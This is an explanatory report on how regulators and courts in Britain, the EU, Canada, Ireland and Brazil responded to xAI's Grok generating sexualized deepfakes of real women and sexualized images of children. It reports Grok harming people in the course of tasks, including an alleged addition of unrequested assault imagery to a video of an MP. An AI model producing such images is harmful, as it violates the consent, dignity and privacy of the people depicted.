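Ofcom explained this gap on February 3. The Act covers services where users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. It does not regulate a chatbot that does none of these things. A chatbot that can generate pornography must check its users' ages, which protects children who might see the material but not the woman in the picture. Ofcom had fined an AI nudification site before it opened the case against X, but for lacking robust age checks.

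Ofcom concluded that it could not investigate the standalone Grok for creating illegal images, but it was still considering whether to investigate xAI over age checks for pornography. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, summarizes the February statement too broadly, as a decision that xAI was outside Ofcom's jurisdiction.

The Act's reach is also less clear for Grok than for a chatbot that keeps every conversation private. Ofcom says images are in scope if people can share them with other users of the chatbot. Grok's website let people share links to what they had made, but Ofcom does not discuss those links in its explanation.

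This gap left out some of the worst material, such as the graphic images that WIRED found through Grok's website. In January, British law already prohibited sharing an intimate image without consent, or threatening to, but creating or requesting one did not become an offense until February 6.

### From the first contact to a final decision

Ofcom contacted X on Monday, January 5, and gave it until Friday to explain how it was protecting users in Britain. X met the deadline, and xAI also replied that day. Ofcom then quickly assessed the evidence and opened the formal investigation the following Monday. The investigation is into X Internet Unlimited Company, the Irish subsidiary that provides X to people in Britain.

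The week after, Ofcom sent X its first legally binding requests for information. A company that answers such a request late, incompletely or inaccurately can be fined for that alone. If the evidence gives Ofcom reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice explaining why. Ofcom can make a final decision, impose a fine and order X to fix the problem only after X has had a chance to respond in full.

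Ofcom has published nothing to show that the case has moved beyond gathering evidence. On February 4, it confirmed in its reply to a *Freedom of Information request* (2026) that it had issued no contravention notices to X or xAI.

Ofcom got faster results on illegal hate and terrorist content. On May 15, X promised to review reports of suspected cases more quickly and to withhold accounts run by banned terrorist organizations from users in Britain. Ofcom (2026) said that X would submit performance data every quarter for a year. The News International reported that by October X had met its targets for the speed of reviews. Ofcom confirmed that these promises were separate from the Grok case (Figueiredo, 2026, *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says*). X does not appear to have made comparable public commitments to Ofcom on intimate images.

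On September 9, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. The warning was to the industry in general and was not a finding against X. The measures are meant to stop such images from spreading on platforms, so they would not help a woman if someone made an image of her with a private chatbot and didn't share it.

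### The narrower case since October

On October 14, Ofcom dropped the child-protection duties from the investigation, at least for now. It had found that, only under specific conditions, accounts without a verified age could see pornography on X that was supposed to be behind an age check. The flaw was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it immediately after Ofcom raised it.

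Ofcom made no finding on whether X had broken these duties and may return to them. It set aside the question of whether children could see pornography on X so that it could concentrate on illegal content and finish the case more efficiently. Sexualized images of children are still part of the investigation, because CSAM is illegal content whoever sees it.

The case still covers how X handles complaints about illegal content. Good Law Project had tested this shortly before the surge by reporting 100 posts it suspected of illegally stirring up racial or religious hatred. X removed or withheld eight of them and did not reply to 44 of the complaints. The group chose the posts itself and none involved intimate images, so the test is weak evidence about Grok. But several women who reported Grok's pictures to X also said they heard nothing back.

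On December 2, almost eleven months after the investigation began, Ofcom's case page still listed it as open and showed no provisional notice. Ofcom had said in February that such investigations typically take months.

### Fines and court orders

The Act limits the fine that Ofcom can impose to

maximum fine = the greater of £18 million and 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue.

The two amounts are equal at a revenue of £180 million, so the 10 percent figure sets the limit for any company with higher revenue. Ofcom uses published guidelines to decide the actual amount, which could be much lower.

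Collecting a fine can be difficult. In an October 6 letter to a House of Lords committee, *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), Ofcom's head of online safety reported that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totaling more than £7 million. Only two providers had paid, and they paid £135,000, less than 2 percent of the total. Most of these providers were small services based overseas, according to Griffiths, who expects larger companies to be more likely to pay. Larger companies also more often have British assets that Ofcom could pursue through the courts.

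In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court for "business disruption measures". The court can order advertisers or payment companies to stop working with a service, or internet providers to block it in Britain. It may do so only if the order is appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm to people there.

The breach must also be continuing. X announced its ban on undressing real people two days after the investigation opened. If that change and later ones brought X into line with the Act, Ofcom could still fine it for what happened before, but could no longer ask for a block. In late January, reporters still got Grok to make pictures that undressed real people, but some of those pictures came from private tools that the Act may not cover, so they would not necessarily help Ofcom in court.

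### Why the case is slow, and what Ofcom wants

Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs on October 20 that he had often heard the regulator called slow or legalistic. He said it had spent much of its time writing the codes it measures companies against, and that the companies fight back in court. That week, two people from Ofcom's side were facing 50 lawyers from Meta, TikTok and X. He said Ofcom would not take "stupid risk profiles on key legal cases", according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026).

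Cheshire also said that Ofcom did not know what Grok had done with nudification until it investigated. The pictures were public, but Ofcom has to judge what X knew about the risk, what checks it had and how it responded to reports, and most of that evidence is inside the company. A rushed decision would also give X easy grounds for appeal. These are good reasons for the investigation to take months, but they don't explain why Ofcom needed until October to narrow its scope.

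Even a fast investigation would not have stopped the surge, which was largely over within days of Ofcom opening the case. Ofcom would have needed a way to act before proving that the company had broken the law. The existing law allows interim court orders, but Griffiths wrote that they require nearly as much evidence as a full order. To get one, Ofcom must show that a company is likely to be breaking the law and that the harm is too serious to delay action.

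He proposed that Parliament consider several changes:

- Ofcom could get an interim order if it had grounds to suspect a breach and the matter was urgent enough.
- A court could restrict a service that had stopped breaking the law but could easily start again.
- A court could restrict a service simply because it had not paid a fine.
- One court order could be extended to copies of a blocked site without a new application.
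- Ofcom could itself order a company to take temporary action in an urgent case, without going to court.

The last power would have been the most useful against Grok. With it, Ofcom might have told X to switch off image editing for users in Britain while it investigated. The proposals on unpaid fines and copied sites matter mainly for small overseas services. Griffiths acknowledged that the emergency power would need limits and safeguards. Without them, a regulator could restrict a service on a suspicion that later proved wrong.

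### The dispute over a ban

Keir Starmer, then prime minister, raised the possibility of a ban four days before Ofcom opened its investigation. In a radio interview on January 8, he said he wanted "all options to be on the table", according to CBS News' *U.K. says ban on Elon Musk's X platform "on the table"* (2026). When X limited Grok's public image replies to subscribers, a government spokesperson called the change "insulting" to victims, saying it turned creating unlawful images into a premium service.

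Starmer could not impose a ban himself. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the government would fully support Ofcom if it decided to use its blocking powers. Nick Anstead, who studies political communication at the London School of Economics, found it notable that ministers kept calling this Ofcom's decision. He predicted that an argument about free speech would overshadow the original reason for acting (Nolan, 2026, *U.K. investigation into X over allegedly illegal deepfakes*).

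Musk had already accused the British government of censorship and asked why it was "so fascist". Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican member of the US House of Representatives, threatened to advance legislation to sanction Starmer and "Britain as a whole" if he succeeded in banning X. Sarah Rogers, an under-secretary at the US State Department, wrote that Britain was considering a "Russia-style X ban, to protect them from bikini images", according to The Independent's *US official warns UK against ‘Russia-style’ ban on X over AI-generated images* (2026).

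Rogers's description leaves out the sexualized images of children, which were a large part of why Ofcom acted. American politicians were also less united than these threats suggest. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, said many of Grok's pictures were unacceptable and violated the Take It Down Act, which he had sponsored. David Lammy, Britain's deputy prime minister, said Vice President JD Vance had agreed with him that such images were "entirely unacceptable". Vance had previously accused European online safety rules of suppressing political speech.

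Starmer replied to Musk on January 15 that "free speech is not the freedom to violate consent", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Starmer stands by possible X ban despite threats from US* (2026). The fact-checking charity Full Fact argued in *Censorship, public safety and the limits of free speech* (2026) that acting against Grok was nothing like real censorship, such as Iran's internet blackout. In polling of the British public cited by the New Statesman (2026), 97 percent said that AI tools should not be allowed to generate sexually explicit content of children, and 96 percent said the same of adults. But the questions were not about banning X, and people could object to both the images and a ban.

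Civil-liberties groups made a better case against blocking X than Musk did. FIRE, an American free-speech organization, argued that Britain should prosecute the people who make and share unlawful content instead of closing a network that tens of millions use. In *UK threat to ban X reveals how safety rhetoric becomes censorship infrastructure* (2026), New Zealand's Free Speech Union warned that online safety rules quickly grow from removing illegal content to silencing entire platforms. Blocking X would have cut off a great deal of lawful speech, most of it unrelated to Grok. In February, Ofcom also cited the effect on freedom of expression as the reason it would not routinely seek a block.

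Prosecuting users would not have been enough, though, because many were anonymous or abroad, and people who only made a picture had not yet committed an offense. Unlike a printing press, to which FIRE also compared it, Grok generated the pictures itself and published them from an account that xAI runs.

Musk complained instead that Britain was singling out X when other AI tools could edit pictures the same way. But the rival chatbots Reuters tested had refused the kind of requests that Grok accepted, and none of them replied to strangers' photographs on a social network.

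### Jess Asato's claim against xAI

A privacy claim could cover the private images that the Online Safety Act does not. On June 3, the Labour MP Jess Asato sued xAI in the High Court in London for misuse of private information and breaches of data protection law. These laws govern what a company does with someone's personal information, so her claim does not depend on whether other users saw the images. Britain's data protection authority is also investigating X and xAI.

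On January 6, Asato criticized the use of AI to undress women. Around January 11, users began asking Grok for sexualized images of her. Her court filing also describes a video, made from a television interview with her, that depicts a group of men assaulting her. She alleges that Grok added elements that no user had requested, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026). If she can prove this, xAI will find it harder to place all the responsibility on users.

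Her main argument concerns Grok's design. She alleges that xAI weakened earlier filters and that Grok's system prompt instructed it to "assume good intent" and placed "no restrictions on adult sexual content". In the published instructions that Ars Technica examined in January, "no restrictions" applied to fictional adult content. The court may therefore have to decide which instructions Grok was following and whether they affected edits of real people.

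Jess Asato's lawyer, Ravi Naik, called the outcome "a choice, not a glitch" in Computer Weekly's *Labour MP Jess Asato launches legal action over Grok deepfakes* (2026), which describes the case as the first English claim over the generation of deepfakes. Asato wants to establish that companies can be liable for how they design AI systems, the Associated Press (2026) reported. The law firm Slaughter and May says her claim raises fundamental questions about developers' liability for what their products generate. More than 100 campaigners and organizations support the case, as does Starmer, who told the House of Commons in June that he was "100% behind" Asato. xAI had not filed a defense when JURIST reported on the case in July.

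Naik's firm has had the images removed. Asato is seeking damages and a declaration that xAI acted unlawfully. In July she also asked for an order requiring xAI to delete every copy of the images, stop training on her data and permanently prevent Grok from generating images of her. The last demand could be hard to carry out, because Grok would presumably need to recognize her face in order to refuse. It would also protect only Asato. A ruling that xAI's design was unlawful would matter more to other women, because they could rely on it in their own claims.

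## What has the European Union done under the Digital Services Act?

The European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA) against the largest platforms, opened formal proceedings against X over Grok on January 26, 2026. The case is about whether X assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its network. By early December 2026, the Commission had published no preliminary findings, a step it must take before it can fine X. It had already fined X €120 million under the DSA in December 2025, but for breaches unrelated to Grok.

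### What the DSA requires of X

X is subject to the DSA's strictest rules. According to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*, these rules apply to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population.

Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires these platforms to assess "systemic risks" at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights such as privacy and dignity. The adopted text published by the Council of the EU also lists harm to elections and public security, gender-based violence, and serious damage to people's physical or mental well-being.

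This makes the EU's case broader than Britain's. Ofcom is investigating how X handled illegal content, and many of Grok's bikini pictures may have been legal. The Commission can also ask whether X considered how such pictures would affect the women in them, even when the pictures were legal.

The assessment must also consider "intentional manipulation" of the service, so X had to think in advance about users who would attempt it. This makes the companies' complaint about "adversarial users" a weak defense.

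Article 35 then requires the platform to reduce the risks it has found with "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures. It could change a feature's design, test its algorithms or add protections for children. The article also suggests prominently marking realistic fakes, but a label would have done little for Grok's victims, who were humiliated even though anyone reading the thread could see that a user had asked for the picture.

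Once a year, the platform must pay an independent auditor to check its compliance. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to adopt the recommendations or explain why it won't. The platform must send its risk assessment to the Commission as soon as the assessment is complete, but it has until three months after receiving the audit report to publish the assessment, and may leave out confidential information. The public may therefore learn how a platform assessed a feature's risks only long after the feature launched.

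### What the Commission can do

The Commission can demand documents, inspect offices and order a platform to explain its algorithms. If it thinks the platform broke the law, it must send preliminary findings and give the company at least 14 days to reply. It can then adopt a non-compliance decision, which orders the company to fix the problem and may include a fine if the breach was intentional or negligent. The limit is

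maximum fine = 6% × total worldwide annual turnover.

A company with a turnover of €1 billion could therefore pay up to €60 million. If it still didn't comply, the Commission could add periodic payments of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover, or about €137,000 a day. The Commission can also fine a company up to 1 percent of its annual turnover for giving it misleading information.

The limit depends on the turnover of the platform's "provider", and the article on fines does not specify whether that includes a parent company. This could greatly affect the limit for X, because SpaceX has owned the whole group since February.

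The investigation could end without a fine if X offers commitments and the Commission makes them legally binding. The Commission could seek to have X blocked only if it had exhausted its other powers and the breach continued and caused serious harm. It would then ask the Irish regulator to take the matter to a judicial authority, because X has its EU base in Ireland.

### From the document order to formal proceedings

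The Commission sent X a request for information about Grok on September 19, 2025, months before the surge, according to the press release on the January proceedings, which IT-Online reprinted. Some of the questions concerned antisemitic content that Grok's account had generated that summer.

On January 8, 2026, the Commission ordered X to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of the year. GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents* reports that this extended an earlier order about X's algorithms and the spread of illegal content. The Commission had not yet opened an investigation, and The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok* describes the order as preventive. The order preserved evidence but did not require X to change Grok. The Commission will probably need to extend it again if the case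 is still open in January 2027.

The formal proceedings followed on January 26, when the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a new investigation and the extension of an older one. The new investigation examines whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its network, and whether it sent the Commission a special risk report before launching functions with a critical impact. The older investigation, into how X recommends posts, now also covers X's switch to a recommender system based on Grok. That system doesn't make pictures, but it can affect how far they spread.

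The Commission wrote that the risks "seem to have materialised", but added that opening the case did not prejudge its outcome. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission would determine whether X had treated Europeans' rights as "collateral damage of its service".

The press release probably makes a small error in citing Article 42(2) for the suspected failure to submit a risk report. In the adopted law, that paragraph covers reports on content moderation staff, and the duty to submit risk reports is in Article 42(4).

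When the Commission opened the proceedings, national regulators also lost their power to enforce the DSA over the same suspected breaches. A woman in Poland can still complain to her national regulator about Grok, but the Commission now decides whether X broke the DSA. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, is helping with the investigation. Ireland's separate data protection inquiry is based on a different law.

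### Why the Commission did not order X to stop

The DSA allows the Commission to order interim measures during an investigation, without a court's permission, if there is initial evidence of a breach and an urgent risk of serious damage to users. Ofcom has no such power, and its head of online safety has asked Parliament to consider a similar one.

The power was of little use against the surge because the Commission can use it only within formal proceedings, which it opened on January 26, after the surge had ended. A spokesman had already called some of Grok's output illegal on January 5. If the Commission had opened proceedings that day, it could have tried to make X switch off image editing in the EU while Grok was still posting thousands of sexualized images an hour.

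In January the Commission said it might still impose interim measures "in the absence of meaningful adjustments" to X, but it does not appear to have done so. Twelve days earlier, X had announced its ban on undressing real people, and sexualized pictures had become much rarer in public replies. Reporters could still get Grok to undress people in late January, which was an argument for acting. But some of their pictures came from private tools, and the Commission's case is about Grok's functions on X.

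### Where the case stands

In July, *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report carried by Lecourrier.vn, described the Grok investigation as separate and still open. On December 3, Vergnolle also described it as unfinished.

Ten months without preliminary findings is not unusual under the DSA. The Commission announced preliminary findings about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram the same day, about 31 months after opening that case, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). It fined X just under two years after opening its first case against the company. At that pace, a decision on Grok would come around January 2028.

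The decision may come faster because the Commission promised to treat the case as a priority and most of the pictures were public. The Commission should also be able to check easily whether X sent it a risk report before adding the "Edit Image" button. It is investigating this point, which suggests that it received no report or an inadequate one.

### Did X have to assess Grok?

X has published three annual risk reports under the DSA, and Vergnolle found that none of them mentioned Grok. In a forthcoming study of the legal and technical links between X and Grok, she concludes that Grok is either part of X's own service or a "related system" under Article 34, and that X should have assessed it in either case. She argues that the assessments lose much of their value if platforms can decide which services to leave out, and she wants the Commission to set clear limits on what they can exclude.

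She also criticizes how the reports covered the protection of minors. They focused mostly on checking ages and limiting children's access to X, with little about what adults might do with a child's photograph. One report called CSAM a "highly adversarial area" but still classified its spread on X as a "low risk item" because X considered its controls sufficient.

This rating is the closest available evidence of X's position, since X does not appear to have published a detailed reply to the Commission's case. But X could base several defenses on the text of the DSA.

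X could argue that it did not have to discuss Grok by name, because the law requires platforms to assess risks rather than products. Its reports covered the spread of CSAM, and a picture is equally illegal whether a person or Grok made it. But Article 34 also requires platforms to consider how the design of their service affects each risk, and Grok changed X's design a great deal. X's own interface could now produce abusive pictures, whereas previously the risk came from people uploading them.

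The Commission's recent decisions also count against this defense. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026) reports that the Commission fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million. Temu's risk assessment had relied on general information about online shopping instead of examining its own service. The Commission also called Meta's assessment of children under 13 on its platforms "incomplete and arbitrary", partly because it had not adequately considered outside evidence. X had similar evidence about Grok from 404 Media's May 2025 report. The Center is not a neutral observer of X, which once sued it, but these conclusions are the Commission's own and concern other companies.

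X could also argue that Grok is a separate service. Article 34 requires platforms' risk assessments to be "specific to their services", and a different company, xAI, develops Grok and offers it on its own website and app. Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards* reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT for the DSA's extra rules, so it has already treated a chatbot as a service in its own right. If Grok's website is also a separate service, it would need its own designation, and it may have too few EU users to qualify. More than half of Grok's estimated 83.5 million monthly users would have to be in the EU to pass the threshold.

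This argument works well for the website and app, but poorly for Grok's public account. When Grok replied to a woman's post with an altered picture, the picture spread through X. The law covers the spread of illegal content through a platform and any risk from "the use made of" it, so X would have had to consider these pictures even if an unrelated company had owned Grok. The Commission may not accept the separation at all. In its press release, it called Grok a tool "developed by the provider of X", and *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) says that both X and Grok are subject to the DSA.

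The "Edit Image" button is harder to classify because users clicked it on X, but Grok's website did the editing. X could argue that the button was only a new link to an existing tool and therefore unlikely to have a "critical impact". But the button appeared on pictures across X when the company already knew how people were using Grok. If platforms only had to assess tools hosted on their own sites, they could avoid the law by moving risky features to another site.

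Vergnolle's conclusion is therefore strongest for the public replies, where the surge was concentrated. Her conclusion about the website is hard to judge because the full study is available only on request. Her article also overstates how clear the law is by counting all of the Center's estimated 23,000 sexualized images of children as CSAM.

### The separate €120 million fine

X faces more than one case under the DSA, and reports often mention them together.

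| What the case covers | Opened | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Blue checkmarks, advertising records and researchers' access to data | December 2023 | €120 million fine; X has appealed |
| Handling of illegal content, and recommender systems | December 2023; extended in January 2026 | Open |
| Grok's functions on X | January 2026 | Open; no preliminary findings |

The Commission imposed the fine on December 5, 2025, about three weeks before the surge. It found that X had misled users by selling blue checkmarks that had once verified an account's owner. It also found that X had kept an inadequate public record of its advertisements and had obstructed researchers who wanted its data. Two days later, X closed the Commission's advertising account. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, accused the Commission of using an "exploit" in X's advertising tool.

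X appealed in February 2026. On July 15, the Commission accepted X's plan to fix the problems and gave the company six months to carry it out. X promised to improve its advertising database and to answer researchers' requests for data promptly and free of charge. It had already relabeled accounts with blue checkmarks as "premium" instead of "verified". None of these measures restricts what Grok can make, but the promise to researchers could help outsiders study Grok's output, since AlgorithmWatch says X blocked its research into AI-made sexual images.

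### Pressure from Washington

The Trump administration has attacked the DSA as censorship and has directed its strongest actions at the €120 million fine or the law as a whole. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the fine "an attack on all American tech platforms and the American people". A few weeks later, the administration imposed sanctions on five Europeans and barred them from entering the United States. They included Thierry Breton, a former commissioner and one of the law's main architects. When the Commission opened the Grok case in January, Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X Probed by EU Over Grok’s Spread of Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) noted that the move risked more criticism from the White House.

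On September 24, the US Justice Department announced that it had applied to support X's appeal at the EU's General Court. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that this was the second time in three months that the department had intervened on behalf of a Musk company. The first was in a lawsuit over the gas turbines that power an xAI data center. Brett Shumate, head of the department's civil division, said the Commission was trying to reach "American companies not present or operating within its jurisdiction".

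That is a strange description of X, which has millions of users in the EU and a base in Ireland. The description may refer to X's American parent companies, but the statement Cook and Chan quote includes no explanation. If the court accepted a broad version of this argument, X could presumably use it against the Grok investigation too.

Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied that the EU had a "sovereign right" to make laws to protect its citizens and that the Commission had "a lot of evidence". Asked whether the Justice Department had given any warning, he said, "We do not need to be informed about anything." He did not expect the case to affect relations with Washington, including talks on tariffs.

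The charge of censorship does not fit the Grok case well. According to PPC Land, Margrethe Vestager, a former commissioner, and two co-authors argued in January that the DSA's risk assessments address how platforms are designed, not individual posts. The Commission is asking whether X considered the dangers of an image tool before launching it, which X could have done without removing anyone's opinions. Some of the pictures may also be illegal in the United States. Vergnolle worries that if the Commission can't enforce the law here, it will struggle even more with disputed subjects such as disinformation.

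Nobody outside the Commission can say whether American pressure has slowed the Grok investigation. The Commission's preliminary findings against Meta in December show that it is still willing to accuse large American companies of breaking the DSA, though such findings carry no fine.

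## Did Grok break privacy law?

Canada's privacy commissioner found on June 11, 2026 that X Corp. and xAI had broken Canadian privacy law, but he has no power to fine them. Regulators in Ireland and Britain can impose large fines, but neither appears to have announced a decision by early December. Brazilian authorities told X in February that its fixes were not good enough.

### Why a photograph is personal data

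Personal data means information about a person who can be identified. A recognizable face is enough, so a photograph counts even without a name attached. A picture altered by Grok counts too. The body is fake, but the picture still appears to be about a particular woman, and the Privacy Commissioner of Canada concluded that it is her personal information even though it is false. Brazil's data protection authority reached the same conclusion in a technical note of January 20 (ANPD, 2026), and added that generating such a picture is itself "processing", the legal term for almost anything one can do with personal data.

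The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for all processing of personal data, and Britain has kept its own version of the law. Article 6 lists six possible bases, including consent and a company's "legitimate interests", provided that the interests of the person in the picture do not outweigh them. A photograph's being public is not one of the six. Someone who posts a vacation photo for friends has not agreed to let a company make a sexual picture from it. Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, considers sharing a photo and generating sexual images from it to be incompatible purposes. It also notes that Grok's design affects people who do not use X, since anyone can upload their photographs.

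In a passage quoted in Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, Italy's authority wrote that, besides having an Article 6 basis, deepfakes must meet one of the conditions in Article 9(2) for using especially sensitive data, such as data about a person's sex life. One of those conditions covers data that people have clearly made public themselves. It would hardly help xAI, because a woman who posts a clothed photo of herself has not made a nude image public.

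Content law covers whether a picture is illegal and, usually, whether anyone shared it, while data protection law covers whether the company was allowed to make the picture at all. Data protection law can therefore apply to a picture that someone makes on Grok's website and never shares, which Ofcom mostly cannot investigate, and to a bikini picture too mild to count as an intimate image. But it doesn't cover pictures of invented people, so it offers little protection against AI-made CSAM that shows no real child.

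### The Canadian finding

The commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, investigated X Corp. and xAI under the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA). The act applies to foreign companies with a "real and substantial connection" to Canada. X Corp. reported about 8.8 million daily users there and xAI about 1.3 million. The investigation covered Grok's public account, the chat window inside X, and the separate website and app.

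Dufresne found that both companies had broken two kinds of duty, the first of which concerns consent. Principle 4.3 of the law requires a person's knowledge and consent, and Principle 4.3.4 requires companies to consider how sensitive the information is when choosing what form of consent to seek. Dufresne concluded that sexualized deepfakes require express consent because they are sensitive, they can cause serious harm, and people would not expect them to result from their ordinary photographs. The companies acknowledged that they had no process for obtaining consent from the people depicted.

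The other duty, in section 5(3), limits companies to purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. Dufresne accepted that the companies had a legitimate business interest in offering an image editor, but not in offering one that makes sexualized deepfakes of people without their consent. He thought they could have built a safer editor at a comparable cost, and that the harm to the people depicted clearly outweighed any benefit to the companies.

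He also recognized that checking everyone's consent may be impractical on a large social network, but he did not accept this as an excuse because the companies had created the difficulty themselves. If they couldn't verify consent, they needed safeguards that effectively stopped Grok from making these pictures.

### What X and xAI argued

The companies mainly argued that users "bear primary responsibility" for what they generate. X Corp. said the user initiates and determines any use of personal information when instructing Grok's account, and xAI similarly described generating a picture as something the user does. Both companies also argued that PIPEDA did not require them to obtain consent because people use the tools for "personal" and "artistic" purposes.

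Dufresne replied that the companies themselves collect the photographs and instructions and process them with a tool they built, host and offer commercially, so a user's private purpose does not make the companies' own activity private.

The companies also defended their response to the surge, telling Dufresne that on January 8 they stopped Grok's public account from answering requests for sexualized deepfakes of identifiable people, and that on January 14 they extended this to the chat window, website and app. The January 8 change helps explain why AI Forensics found so few people in minimal attire by mid-January. xAI may well have added a filter on January 14, but if so, it did not work reliably, since the app still undressed a reporter in the CBS News test of January 26.

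X Corp. said in March that these steps had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. Dufresne objected that it was unclear what number had been halved. xAI gave him no figures on how well its measures had worked on the website and app, and said it had no reliable way to count the harmful deepfakes made there. X Corp. had removed 126 posts after users in Canada reported them, but that number depends heavily on victims finding the pictures.

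The companies' own risk documents also weakened their case. X Corp.'s privacy impact assessment did not cover Grok Imagine until March 2026, about eight months after the tool's release. The updated version cited the events of late December as proof that X's incident response was effective. Dufresne disagreed because the main technical restrictions had taken more than ten days to introduce.

### What they agreed to change

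Dufresne made five recommendations. The companies rejected the conclusions of his investigation but accepted all but one of the recommendations.

| Recommendation | Response |
|---|---|
| Suspend Grok Imagine everywhere until the companies show that its safeguards are sufficient | Refused as "not warranted" |
| Create a formal process for anticipating privacy risks in new products, within six months | Agreed; the companies say they already have one and are refining it |
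| Commission a yearly independent audit of the safeguards on every version of Grok | Agreed |
| Document regular searches for deepfakes that get past the safeguards, within six months | Agreed |
| Report on clearer user warnings, better reporting tools and more testing before release, within three months | Agreed |

They also promised quarterly reports with statistics on how well their safeguards work. xAI said it had already made Grok better at recognizing requests to remove clothing and detecting images of minors, and was testing a system that considers the context of a request.

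The companies refused the only recommendation that would have protected people immediately. A suspension would also have stopped a great deal of harmless image-making, and the companies could argue that their new safeguards made it unnecessary. But they had not shown that those safeguards worked. Dufresne pointed out that they had described how the measures "will improve" detection. He therefore classified the complaint as well-founded and not resolved.

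### What the commissioner can enforce

Dufresne can investigate, publish his findings and monitor the companies' promises. He cannot order them to do anything or fine them (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes*, 2026). Only the Federal Court could issue a binding order. Dufresne asked for the power to issue orders and fines himself, and for a law requiring companies to assess privacy risks before high-risk projects (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on investigation into Grok chatbot*, 2026).

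If the companies received Dufresne's report on the day he published it, their six-month deadlines fall around December 11, 2026. Their first quarterly report should have been due in September. His office does not appear to have published any of the companies' reports, so outsiders can't yet judge whether the promises have made Grok safer.

### The Irish inquiry

Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads on X for the whole EU because X has its European base there. On February 17, Data Protection Commission (2026) announced a "large-scale inquiry" into X's Irish subsidiary. It is examining four parts of the GDPR:

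- **Article 5** sets out the basic principles, including that companies must process data lawfully, fairly and transparently.
- **Article 6** requires one of the six legal bases.
- **Article 25** requires data protection "by design and by default", so a company must build safeguards into a product from the start.
- **Article 35** requires a company to assess the impact of high-risk processing before it begins.

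The Canadian evidence could matter most for Article 35. If X's Irish company relied on the same assessment as X Corp., it had no assessment of Grok Imagine during the surge. It may have prepared a separate one for Europe, and the inquiry should establish whether it did.

The maximum fine for breaking Article 5 or 6 is €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Articles 25 and 35, the maximum is half that. X therefore risks a larger fine if the Commission finds that X had no right to make the pictures than if it finds only that X planned badly.

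Privacy International describes the inquiry as an investigation of xAI, but the Commission named only X's Irish company and Grok's functions within X. In the EU, this inquiry probably does not cover Grok's own website and app, although data protection law can apply to them.

The Commission has two other open matters with X that are easy to confuse with this one. In April 2025 it began investigating the use of public posts to train Grok (Data Protection Commission, 2025). In November 2026 it asked X to stop training AI models on information about other people gathered by Grok Bot, an AI agent, and X suspended the practice (EconoTimes, *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*).

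### The British investigations

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office opened investigations into X's Irish subsidiary and xAI on February 3. Because it is investigating both companies, it can examine Grok's private tools as well as its public replies. The private tools mostly fall outside the Online Safety Act.

The ICO is examining whether the companies processed personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they built adequate safeguards into Grok (ICO, 2026). It can order changes and impose a fine of up to £17.5 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of £1 billion could be fined up to £40 million, compared with £100 million under the Online Safety Act if all of that turnover counted towards the Act's limit.

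When the office opened the cases, it had not decided whether either company had broken the law. It said it would not comment further during the investigation, so its silence since then is weak evidence about its progress. Before making a final decision, it must consider the companies' replies to any evidence against them.

### Brazil, Italy and South Korea

ANPD's staff tested Grok between January 9 and 16, using photographs of a colleague. Grok blurred the results and blocked downloads when they asked for explicit pictures of a named person without supplying a photograph. But when they uploaded photographs, the tool changed the person's clothes and placed the person in an intimate, sexualized setting. The staff tested two websites, one of them Grok's own, and their note does not make clear which one produced the edits.

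ANPD also argued that X had contradicted its own rules. X had banned non-consensual intimate images since 2019, which gave people reason to expect that it would not make such images from their photographs. In ANPD's view, offering a tool that did so violated the legal duty of good faith.

ANPD, federal prosecutors and the national consumer agency then jointly recommended changes, including an impact assessment specific to Grok's synthetic content and the permanent suspension of accounts involved in making abusive pictures, according to Fabretti Moraes in *The Grok case in Brazil*. On February 11, the three authorities found X's response insufficient and imposed further obligations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority, Federal Public Prosecutor's Office, and National Consumer Secretariat* (2026). ANPD also opened an administrative case, whose outcome does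 not appear to be public.

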